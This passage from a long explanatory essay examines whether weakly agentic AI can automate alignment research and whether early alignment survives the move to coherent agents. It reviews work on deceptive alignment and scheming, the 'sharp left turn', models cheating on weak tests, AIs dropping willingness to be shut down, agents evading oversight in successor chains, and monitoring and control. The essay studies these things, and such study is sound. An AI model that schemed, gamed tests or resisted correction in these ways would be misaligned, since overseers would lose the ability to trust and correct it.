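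The main limitation is that people had already identified every failure and built a way to measure it. The AI researchers also relied heavily on known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on the same earlier approach. They could try many ideas because each test was quick, but Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. In 48 hours, one AI researcher can do at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day test. If alignment research needs such long tests, it might improve more slowly than capabilities research.

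### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They took research questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the people who had spent months on the questions graded the results.

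Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original researchers found the agents' starting hypotheses similar to their own.

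But the human experts rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon and drawn sweeping conclusions from weak evidence. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better approach. They also forgot instructions, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

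Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement would happen soon. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup and saw most of the same failures, though this agent spent its money too quickly.

These agents failed partly because they were weakly agentic. An agent that pursued its goal more persistently might have kept to its exploration plan and used the rest of its budget. But persistence alone wouldn't have enabled it to judge which experiment was worth running, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that several more weeks would have led either agent to a positive result. A person could supply some of the missing judgement by reviewing the project each morning and sending the agent back to an idea it had dropped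 too early. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human idea gave no advantage on their measurable tasks, but that may not hold for open-ended questions.

Weakly agentic systems could do open-ended research as part of a team if human direction is enough. If it isn't, developers may train agents to pursue research results over weeks, which would encourage the persistence that worries Soares.

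### How quickly these results may date

Newer models are much better at some scientific work. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completes 10% of Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, such as analysing data and running simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Both experiments therefore understate what AI could do by September 2026, but the new scores measure performance on well-defined tasks more than the ability to choose a research direction. The same review reports that people have found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had passed automated review.

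Review scores can also make the papers look better than they are. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by Anthropic's Claude Code agent averaged 5.45, between the averages for human papers that a leading conference rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But those two averages differ by only 0.25 points, so the scores barely distinguish good research from bad.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning AI that people can direct to do a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would also work on alignment under human supervision, by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day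 of work by its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and the agents do limited pieces of it.

The claim comes from OpenAI's own measurements, but it fits the experiments. AI can do much of the work once somebody has defined the task. A weakly agentic intern could therefore be very useful to alignment researchers who know what to ask for, but much less useful if the main problem is that nobody knows which tasks to give it.

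### Whether the hard part needs a dangerous agent

In the discussion of Leike's proposal, Christiano said Yudkowsky's objection was that AI clever enough to help with alignment will already be trying to kill people, and added that Yudkowsky had never really explained why. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* makes the argument more fully. It holds that difficult new science requires a certain level of general ability and goal-directedness, and that this level is enough for a catastrophe if the AI is misaligned. The AI would have many chances to take a disastrous, irreversible step while doing the equivalent of years of human work.

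Carlsmith calls the strongest form of this view "if science then scheming", where scheming means secretly working to gain power. He replies that it implies bold predictions about which kinds of science AI can do without scheming. By 2026, AI had disproved a mathematical conjecture and found training methods that reduce deception, and the agents involved showed little sign of hidden long-term aims. This counts against the broad claim that original research requires a dangerous agent, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expects the danger to arise with harder problems.

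Whether weakly agentic systems can do alignment research depends largely on whether people can divide the hard problems into smaller ones. A hundred AI systems might each spend a day on part of a question that would take one researcher several months. But some problems may require a single mind to understand all the parts at once. A large group of systems can also be dangerous even if its members are not. A commenter on *Could we automate AI alignment research?* argues that people could safely run one AI researcher of roughly human ability at human speed without understanding how it works, but not a huge system of fast copies. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents working together supports this concern.

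Even Christiano wasn't confident that AI would help with alignment in time. He gave roughly even odds that AI would surpass people at advancing AI before it did so at advancing alignment.

### Whether good-looking work is good

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to Leike's plan on different grounds. Training AI to write proposals that impress human reviewers also rewards proposals that fool the reviewers. Only a small fraction of the possible proposals that look good are also correct, so selecting for approval alone will probably produce a bad one.

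Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and reviewers accept 45 of those along with 19 (2%) of the unsound ones. About 70% of the accepted proposals are then sound. If AI learns to write more convincing proposals, so that reviewers still accept 45 sound ones but now accept 190 (20%) of the unsound ones, only about 19% of the accepted proposals are sound.

Christiano replied that the same counting argument would apply to people, yet their research isn't almost all persuasive nonsense. He also thought that recognising good work is usually easier than producing it. A bad proposal may easily fool someone who reads it for ten minutes, but when well-informed critics spend a long time looking for flaws, good work soon becomes easier to produce than a convincing fake. Wentworth answered that people can trust their own thinking in a way they can't trust an AI's. He added that checking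 is easy mainly in fields with precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment lacks such definitions.

Another commenter pointed to cryptography, where people have often trusted systems that turned out to have flaws. Christiano accepted that people make such mistakes, but still thought recognising a good cryptographic system, or an attack on one, was easier than inventing it.

Leike doubted that unaided people could reliably reject every bad proposal. He hoped that AI could help by pointing out flaws they would otherwise miss. Rejecting many good proposals does little harm, because AI can always write more, but accepting one bad proposal could be disastrous.

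Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that reviewers could be misled even if no AI is trying to deceive them. AI may make mistakes that look unlike human ones, and training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Someone also has to combine many results to judge whether a new model is safe, and those results may all depend on the same assumption.

For example, suppose ten tests would each miss a scheming model half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption that makes them useless, the chance is about 1 in 10, and more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want to train AI to make these judgements reliably, but they think the existing methods still have serious gaps.

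This objection is stronger than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because it applies to weakly agentic systems as much as to coherent agents. It is weakest where experiments can expose a mistake before anyone relies on the result. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a bad method usually failed on the benchmarks within about an hour, whereas a bad argument that a superintelligent system will remain safe might fail only once, after people have built the system.

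### An untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty

*Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (Dickens, 2025) argues that people can reject the plan without settling any of these details. Its reason is that alignment is a problem of unknown difficulty that AI companies don't expect to solve themselves, and they propose to solve it by relying on slightly superhuman AI, which nobody has ever done.

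The method is slightly better tested after the experiments of 2026, in which AI measurably improved the alignment of other AI. But those experiments involved systems that people could still check, and Dickens is concerned with what happens when the AIs doing the research become more capable than their supervisors. The experiments also don't show how hard the remaining problem is, so the ten failures they reduced could be most of the work or a tiny part of it.

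Carlsmith accepts much of this uncertainty but thinks the alternatives are no more reassuring. People could hope that alignment is easy, that powerful AI is a long way off, or that governments will agree to a long pause, but he doesn't want to depend on any of these. He also thinks automated research would be useful even if it never solved alignment. For example, it could find evidence that a system is dangerous, which would give people a reason to stop.

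That makes automated research useful alongside a slowdown in AI development, but a poor reason to speed it up. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that capabilities researchers can usually recover from a failure and try again, while alignment researchers may not be able to. Capabilities research might therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. The people least worried about this risk will also be the most willing to press ahead.

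## Whether alignment achieved early survives the change to coherent agency

Suppose weakly agentic systems are good at alignment research, and developers use the results to make the AI systems of that time behave well. This helps in the long run only if the good behaviour survives the change to coherent agency. A single system might keep good goals as those goals become more stable. Each generation of trustworthy systems might also help people build trustworthy replacements.

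### Understanding the goal before pursuing one

In 2023 David Wheaton, in an entry for an essay contest on AI risk, argued that the order in which a model develops its abilities makes one kind of failure very unlikely. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goal realises that it is in training and cooperates so that it can pursue that goal later, once it has escaped oversight. Wheaton put the chance of this emerging by default in transformative AI below 1%. He argued that it requires four properties:

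- Goal-directedness: the model has goals that concern the outside world.
- Long-term goals: it cares about results far enough ahead that what it gains after escaping oversight outweighs what it gives up before.
- Understanding of the intended goal: it knows what its developers want well enough to fake it.
- Awareness of being trained: it knows that its present actions affect how training will change it.

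Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and, in the process, learns concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically. Developers train it to act on these concepts only afterwards. Wheaton therefore expected the model to understand the intended goal before it had strong goals of its own.

His example is a model that should follow directions unless they violate ethical norms, but has a mistaken idea of those norms. If its goal is to follow the norms as it understands them, it can't be deceptive, because it knows of no difference between its goal and the developers' goal. When the mistake lowers its score, training corrects its understanding, which also improves its goal. By contrast, a model whose goal is to make paperclips can learn more about what its developers want while its goal stays the same.

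Wheaton also thought long-term goals would be hard to reach by accident. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, makes many small changes, each of which improves the model's performance on the current examples. Suppose close oversight will last another year. Extending a model's goals from one hour ahead to two would not improve its performance, because it would still have no reason to pretend to be aligned for a year, and the longer-term goals might distract it from its task. Pretending helps the model achieve its goals only if they extend past the end of the year, and no series of small improvements leads to such goals.

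### What training on long tasks does to the argument

Models do seem to understand the intended goal early, as Wheaton expected, but understanding it isn't enough to make them adopt it. The models that knowingly cheated in METR's tests could already distinguish what people wanted from what would earn a pass.

Wheaton thought a model would have no reason to keep a separate goal once it could aim at the intended one. He assumed that training would include enough examples in which a model with the wrong goal scores worse. But on a programming task with weak automatic tests, a model can score better by satisfying the tests than by doing what the user wanted, which gives it a reason to keep a separate goal. This doesn't refute Wheaton's claim about deception, because he explicitly set aside models that pursue reward directly, but it means his argument can't show that early alignment will last.

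His premise about awareness has also become less plausible. He found it hard to see how pretraining could teach a model that it was in training, yet leading models now often recognise when they are being tested. His argument could still hold as long as goals remain short-term.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is the biggest threat to that last condition. Wheaton expected developers to train long-term goals deliberately, but only after a period of shorter tasks that would give them time to correct the model's aims. He also thought that goals lasting years would require years of training data. But training on week-long tasks would move a model's goals part of the way from lasting an hour to lasting a year, without deception playing any role.

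A model might come to care about more distant results without further training. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a hypothetical future system that can work alone for weeks, although nearly all of its training tasks were much shorter. If a model's skill can extend to tasks longer than those it has practised, its concern for distant results might extend in the same way.

### Whether the order matters

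Wheaton's argument works only if training is path-dependent, so that what a model learns first affects what it finally becomes. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers both possibilities. If path dependence is high, training the same model twice can produce quite different results, whereas if it is low, training always finds roughly the same simple solution.

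Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on identical data and got versions that performed very differently on new tests. But networks learning arithmetic sometimes use poor solutions for a long time and then learn the exact rule, whatever those earlier solutions were. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

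If he is right, aligning a model before it becomes a coherent agent gives no protection, and the outcome depends on which kinds of model are simplest and fastest. Hubinger borrows an analogy in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants what God wants. Martin Luther wants to learn what the Bible says and obey it. Blaise Pascal has other interests but follows it because he fears hell. There are far more possible Pascals than Jesuses, because a Pascal can want almost anything and only one set of values matches God's exactly. Training that favours simple goals would therefore tend to produce schemers, the models Pascal represents.

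One objection is that a schemer must also know exactly what its developers want and consult that knowledge whenever it acts, so a model whose goal is to do what they want might be no more complex than a schemer. Hubinger adds that a schemer has to do extra reasoning before each action, which makes scheming less likely if training favours speed.

Assuming high path dependence, Hubinger starts from much the same order of events as Wheaton but reaches the opposite conclusion. He too expects a model to learn a great deal about the world before its goals are right. At some point it will know more about what its developers want than it uses in choosing its actions. Training could close this gap by making the model aim at what they want, or by turning its crude goals into long-term ones, so that it uses everything it knows about their wishes to appear aligned.

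Hubinger thinks the second change is smaller. It is hard to aim a model at exactly what people want. He compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, usually its mother but possibly a person. Christiano, replying to Wheaton, also thought a deceptive model might be simpler than an honest one, though he thought deception was most likely to begin in pretraining.

Wheaton and Hubinger disagree mainly about how far a partly trained model is from having long-term goals. Longer training tasks reduce that distance, which makes Wheaton's argument weaker than it was in 2023. But the agents that broke rules in 2026 mostly seemed to be trying to get a high score rather than scheming, although a competent schemer would be hard to notice. Wheaton left score-seeking out of his argument, and Hubinger did not consider it the most dangerous failure.

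### Experiments on whether values persist

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) tested the effect of order directly. They wrote a list of values and had an AI model add short comments reflecting those values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only in its final stage for others. Both groups were trained to predict exactly the same text and then received identical training in conversation.

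Models trained on the comments early followed the listed values more closely than models trained on them late. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. The late group did no better on these dilemmas than models never trained on the comments. The early group's advantage over the late group was about 4 percentage points in a small model and 19 in a larger one with more training.

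This is good evidence that order can matter and that values can survive at least one later stage of training. However, Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the later conversations didn't match the character in the comments. Early training also had no advantage in resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Even the larger model had only 3 billion parameters, and the tests involved making choices rather than carrying out long tasks.

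Other values were less durable. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that later training weakened compassion that researchers had instilled towards the end of pretraining, and that the size of the effect depended on the subject of the later training. It also describes earlier work in which as few as ten harmful examples undermined a model's safety training. In a comparison of three kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, training on code damaged safety least, because code had little in common with the alignment data. Training on long programming tasks might therefore leave a model's values mostly intact, provided the scoring rewards honest work.

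If training rewards cheating, the effects can spread. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it deceptive in unrelated situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether the effects of rewarding good behaviour spread too. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model beat a comparison model, trained with equal computing power, on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour.

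In another version, the added conversations were only about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. On programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large improvement but still leaves a lot of cheating.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to damage the models' good behaviour by training them to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model that had practised beneficial traits lost less of that behaviour than the comparison model, although the researchers don't yet know which part of its training protected it. The good traits had developed alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would survive a long period of such training afterwards.

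Developers may also struggle to predict how new training will change a model's existing values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined how training a model to follow one of 66 values changes its behaviour on the others. Patterns in the model's internal activity predicted these changes much better than written descriptions of the values did. Two goals that sound compatible may therefore interfere with each other inside the model.

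### How training can bend a value

A value can also survive in name while its meaning changes. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that is instructed in writing to act in humanity's best interests, but spends most of its training on research for the company that built it. It might sometimes stop to ask whether the work is good for humanity, and conclude that slower AI development would be better. But this takes time away from the task, so the AI scores worse. Training would favour a version that concludes without much thought that its work is beneficial, and that version could still sincerely say that it serves humanity.

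Honesty could change in a similar way. If flexible statements earn better ratings, an AI might come to interpret "always be honest" as forbidding outright lies but allowing statements that are true but misleading.

Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance that a distorted version of the written or intended goals would feature prominently in such a system, compared with 25% for the goals as written. He also gave 50% each to pursuit of reward and to goals that were merely correlated with reward in training. The figures add up to more than 100% because a system can have several kinds of goal. Two colleagues gave quite different answers, and all three said they were extremely uncertain.

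### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares worries about a more sudden failure, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but that its alignment will not.

His main analogy is again human evolution. When humans became able to reason about spreading their genes, they didn't adopt this as their reason for eating and having sex.

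Soares thinks that abilities carry over to new situations because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but that no similar process pulls an AI towards what people want. He also expects a more capable AI to be better at seeing that some of its trained habits, such as letting people switch it off, get in the way of its goals.

He imagines a company that trains an AI to let operators remove it from video games and to give good answers to moral questions. The company concludes alignment is easy. After the left turn, the AI's training against wishful thinking still works, but its willingness to let people shut it down disappears.

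On this view, good behaviour by weakly agentic systems is weak evidence of how AI will behave later. Soares admits this is inconvenient, because sceptics may see no evidence against their position until it is too late. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain impressive thresholds without a left turn, but he couldn't specify them in advance. AI has since done original research without an obvious collapse in its alignment, but Soares was talking about AI that could threaten the whole world.

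The analogy with evolution also gives some reason for hope. Humans kept their ancestors' drives as they became far more capable. What failed to carry over was the goal of spreading genes, which their ancestors never had in mind. If an early AI really values what people intend, its values might last too, but if it has only learned habits that produce the same behaviour in training, it could behave differently once it is more capable. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that most people still want children, and usually their own, so even the goal of spreading genes carried over better than Soares suggests.

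Some people claim the opposite, that alignment carries over further than abilities do. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI will work alone. People can correct a closely supervised system when it meets a new situation, but a system that explores and learns by itself may develop in a direction nobody has checked. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

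### When scattered values become simpler ones

Alignment could also fail gradually, through the same process that makes an agent coherent. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes this process, in which an agent comes to see its many separate values as special cases of a few simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Similarly, utilitarians replace many ordinary moral rules with the single aim of increasing welfare.

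Ngo expects early advanced AI to have a mixture of values, most of them acceptable, and so to behave fairly well. The AI could then simplify those values in better or worse ways.

| Early values | What they might become |
|---|---|
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what people would want under ideal conditions |
| Human morality and cooperation with other AIs | Kindness towards agents in general |
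| Curiosity and a liking for tools or resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Emotional connection and appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |

None of the early values in the table has to be obviously dangerous. The undesirable ones may rarely affect behaviour until the AI combines them into something broader, which might not happen until it meets a new situation. Ngo compares this to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well, but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Because the promise is sincere, tests before the election would find nothing wrong.

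He also describes forces that could preserve alignment. An agent attached to its present values will resist large changes, and developers may encourage this because they want reliable products. AI systems can also be much larger than human brains and learn from more data, so they may need to simplify less. Training can even make values narrower. If an AI behaves well only to serve a hidden goal that hardly ever affects its actions, training might drop the hidden goal and leave an AI that simply values behaving well.

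Reflection could change values more directly. Kokotajlo notes that some people study philosophy and then adopt grand ideologies, and that a capable AI might do the same. He compares this to students who share values but disagree about strange thought experiments, and whose answers might have changed if they had watched a different film the night before. An AI's goals could similarly be settled in familiar situations but unpredictable outside them.

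Many current agents have little chance to reflect in this way because they start each task with no memory of earlier ones. An agent with lasting memory could return to the same question many times and build on its earlier conclusions. That might also do some good, since an AI that cares about honesty could notice that one of its habits is dishonest and try to change it. But people would then be relying on the AI to choose which of its values should take priority.

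### A chain of successors

An AI system doesn't have to stay aligned forever if it can help people build a trustworthy replacement. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* starts with agents that people can trust to do machine learning research that would take a human expert twelve months. People ask these agents to build a system that is trustworthy on twenty-four-month projects, then ask that system to build the next one. Each generation only has to align a slightly more capable one. The first agents have to be safe on research similar to their training tasks, but not with unlimited power.

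A weaker system can supervise a stronger one if it has information the stronger one lacks. For example, it could collect hard forecasting questions about past events, withhold the answers, and score the stronger system's predictions. It could also divide the checking among many copies of itself.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give their usual answer, that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. A commenter on the essay objects that the argument for the chain is circular, because someone still has to judge whether each change makes the next system more obedient or better at escaping oversight.

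Even fairly safe handovers can add up to a risky chain. If each one preserves alignment with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Taking smaller steps improves the odds only if halving the size of a step more than halves its risk, since twenty handovers with a 97.5% chance of success each also give about 60% overall. The handovers may also not be independent. If one method works either every time or never, ten handovers are no riskier than one. But a method might work well until AI reaches some level of ability and then fail, which would make the early successes misleading.

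The calculation also assumes that a failure is permanent. Suppose instead that whenever a generation is misaligned, people have some chance of noticing and making the next one aligned.

| Chance of repair at each handover | Aligned after 10 handovers | Aligned after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 68% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

The probability that a system is aligned keeps falling with each generation if lost alignment is never repaired, but levels off at about 91% if there is an even chance of repair at each generation.

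Repair is more likely if people compare each generation with the original aims and not only with its predecessor, because comparing it with the predecessor alone would miss any faults it inherited. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early Opus 4.8, for instance, people had chosen the failures and the tests, so a fault in Sonnet 5 couldn't change the standard. Developers can also keep older models that they trust, use them to check new ones, and return to them if something goes wrong. Models from different companies might catch faults that one company's models share.

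AI systems could help preserve alignment themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that there may be a "basin of instruction following", in which a system that mostly follows instructions can build one that follows them more reliably. Errors would tend to shrink from each system to the next. This seems plausible for honest mistakes, because a system that aims to follow instructions has a reason to report its own faults.

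Coherent agency could remove that advantage. A weakly agentic system usually has no lasting reason to protect a fault in itself, but a coherent agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the goal, pass it on to its successor and weaken the checks. Passing the goal on might be difficult, since the agent would have to solve an alignment problem of its own, but people could no longer count on its help.

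The odds that the chain ends in alignment therefore depend on when coherent agents appear. Suppose people have an even chance of repairing a misaligned generation until coherent agents arrive, and no chance afterwards. The chain then ends in alignment 60% of the time if coherent agents are there from the start, 78% if they arrive after the seventh of ten handovers, and 91% if they arrive only after the tenth.

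## How much the first kind of AI changes the outcome

The kind of AI that starts a chain of successors affects how soon coherent agents appear in it. Even if the convergence claim is true and every chain eventually produces coherent agents, the first AI could still change the outcome. Its good behaviour might last into later systems, or it might do research that helps people align systems of a quite different kind.

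### Four places to start

Developers started with text predictors, since language models begin by learning to predict text. They could also have started with agents that learn everything by trial and reward, computer emulations of human brains, or narrow tools such as programs that predict protein shapes. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Start | How agentic it is at first | How useful it is before it becomes an agent | How quickly others can turn it into one |
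|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | Hardly at all, though it can imitate an agent | Potentially very useful, since people write about almost everything | Days to add a simple loop; a few years to produce persistent agents |
| Agent trained by reward from scratch | Strongly, within the tasks it has learned | It has no earlier stage | It already is one |
| Brain emulation | As much as the person it copies | It has no earlier stage, but it could do research as people do | It already is one, though others could alter its motives |
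| Narrow tool | Hardly at all | Very useful in its field, but limited help with alignment as a whole | Quick to connect to a program that acts, slow to make general |

An agent trained from scratch is the worst starting point for anyone who hopes to make use of a period when AI is only weakly agentic. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, played to win but could do nothing outside its games. If such a system became general enough to do alignment research, it would already have whatever goals its rewards had produced.

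Narrow tools are safer but can do less of the alignment work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to limit a system, such as confining its knowledge to one field, restricting its actions or letting it plan only a short way ahead. A system with all these limits could search code for backdoors, but it couldn't judge whether a whole plan for aligning a new model made sense.

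### Using a predictor while it lasts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues for getting as much as possible out of text predictors. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The model's "cameras" are the processes that collect text from the internet. A prompt specifies what the cameras have recorded so far, and the model predicts what they will record next. For example, someone could give it a researcher's notes from the first day of a project and ask for the notes from a year later. To answer well, it would have to predict what the researcher did in between.

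A pure predictor can describe agents without being an agent. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never chooses its early words to make later ones easier to predict. They expect prediction to be the easiest objective to train into a model because it is simple. They consider using such a predictor the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

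A predictor becomes dangerous when people ask it for too much. If someone requests alignment research far better than any human has written, the most likely author may be an AI, possibly one trying to mislead its readers. The predictor would then write what that AI would write, even though the predictor has no aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues want prompts that keep a trustworthy human as the most likely author. But a prompt can only specify what appears in the data, not what is true, so typing "New York Times" above an article doesn't establish that the newspaper published it.

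A predictor is therefore most useful up to about the level of the best human researchers. That may be enough, since Carlsmith's goal for automated alignment research is AI that matches top human experts.

### A predictor meant to stay one

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, wants to build a predictor that never develops goals. His proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help scientists, to check the actions of AI agents before they take them, and to help people build more capable AI safely.

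In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit LawZero published a mathematical case for the predictor's safety. The argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, relies on two features of training:

- The training data separates facts from claims. "This drug is safe" might become "the manufacturer claimed in March that this drug is safe". The predictor then learns to explain why someone made the claim, and not to repeat it.
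- Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. It therefore has no direct incentive to influence events.

A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. But a separate safeguard uses the predictor to estimate how likely each answer or action is to cause harm, and withholds anything too risky. The safeguard would fail only if the predictor underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 such errors, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are.

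But the errors might not be independent, just as safety tests can share a false assumption. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper also sets out what separating facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test the assumptions.

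One critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, expects the system to suffer the same alignment failures as agents, and finds it hard to see how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The predictor in the 2026 design can forecast the effects of its own answers, and the design depends on the predictor having no preference among those effects rather than on its being unable to model itself.

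The convergence claim could also be true of Scientist AI, because the safety case doesn't stop anyone from putting the predictor inside an agent. LawZero is already working on agentic versions. In those versions, as in Tallinn's "master" program, separate code queries the predictor and acts on the answers. LawZero wants people to be able to inspect that code and the predictor to block harmful actions. If this works, starting with Scientist AI makes a lasting difference, because people can read and change the resulting agent's goals. But a rival who removes the check on harmful actions will probably get a faster agent.

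### Emulation and a second transition

Brain emulations would be agents from the first day, so the case for starting with them has to be different. Nick Bostrom examines it in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group, gives three possible advantages of emulations over other AI, along with his doubts about each:

- People understand human minds better than artificial ones. However, they know less about how a modified emulation would behave, and developers can design an AI to be understandable.
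- Emulations would inherit human values. But a copy good enough to do a job might not be good enough to preserve a person's character, and people are often not very nice.
- Takeoff might be slower, perhaps because emulations would be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. The writer of the summary disputes this and sees an unusual reason to expect emulation to arrive abruptly.

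The attempt might also fail dangerously. Developers could learn enough about the brain from emulation research to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. This AI would lack the human values that made emulation attractive.

Even if emulation succeeds, people may later build other kinds of advanced AI, in which case the world would go through two dangerous transitions. The second might be safer than it would have been without the first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference.

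Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much safer the second transition becomes. Suppose that going straight to advanced AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that emulation carries a 10% risk. If the later transition to AI carries a 15% risk, the total is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%,

which is better than 30%. If the later transition carries a 25% risk, the total is 32.5%, which is worse. The two routes are equally risky when the later transition carries a risk of about 22%. Emulation therefore has to do more than go well itself. It has to remove at least a quarter of the danger from what follows.

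Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but its total effect is unclear. By his reasoning, promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that humans can learn by themselves to control AI, and who worries less about neuromorphic AI and a second transition.

### If the dangerous AI comes from elsewhere

Byrnes also expects two transitions, with language models in place of emulations. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that researchers will eventually discover a different approach, "brain-like AGI", which would use the same kinds of learning methods as the human brain without copying a particular brain. He guesses that someone could train a human-level version on about one gaming graphics card, and that turning a seemingly irrelevant system into a superintelligence would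 take at most 30 person-years of further work. He says the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the alignment of language models won't carry over to brain-like AI. Language models learn to behave like people by predicting what people write, so training on polite replies makes them more likely to reply politely. A brain-like AI would treat the same replies only as facts about the world. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but won't join the queue unless they already want some. Similarly, a brain-like AI could learn everything about human kindness without becoming kind. What it wanted would depend on its reward function, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a safe one.

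He doesn't expect trusted language models to be good supervisors either. If a more advanced AI spends six months developing a plan for a new company, a weaker AI that checks one decision in a thousand can't judge that decision without knowing what the stronger one has learned. But learning all of that might change the weaker AI's motives.

Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, accepts that aligning the two kinds of AI could be very different. But he expects training on human feedback, and methods for interpreting models and controlling untrusted AI, to work on both. He also thinks developers would probably use language models as parts of the new system, and that worse versions would come first, so people would have some time to adapt their methods. This reply is more convincing for monitoring and control than for values, because a language model inside a larger agent might supply knowledge of what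 people want without making the agent care about it.

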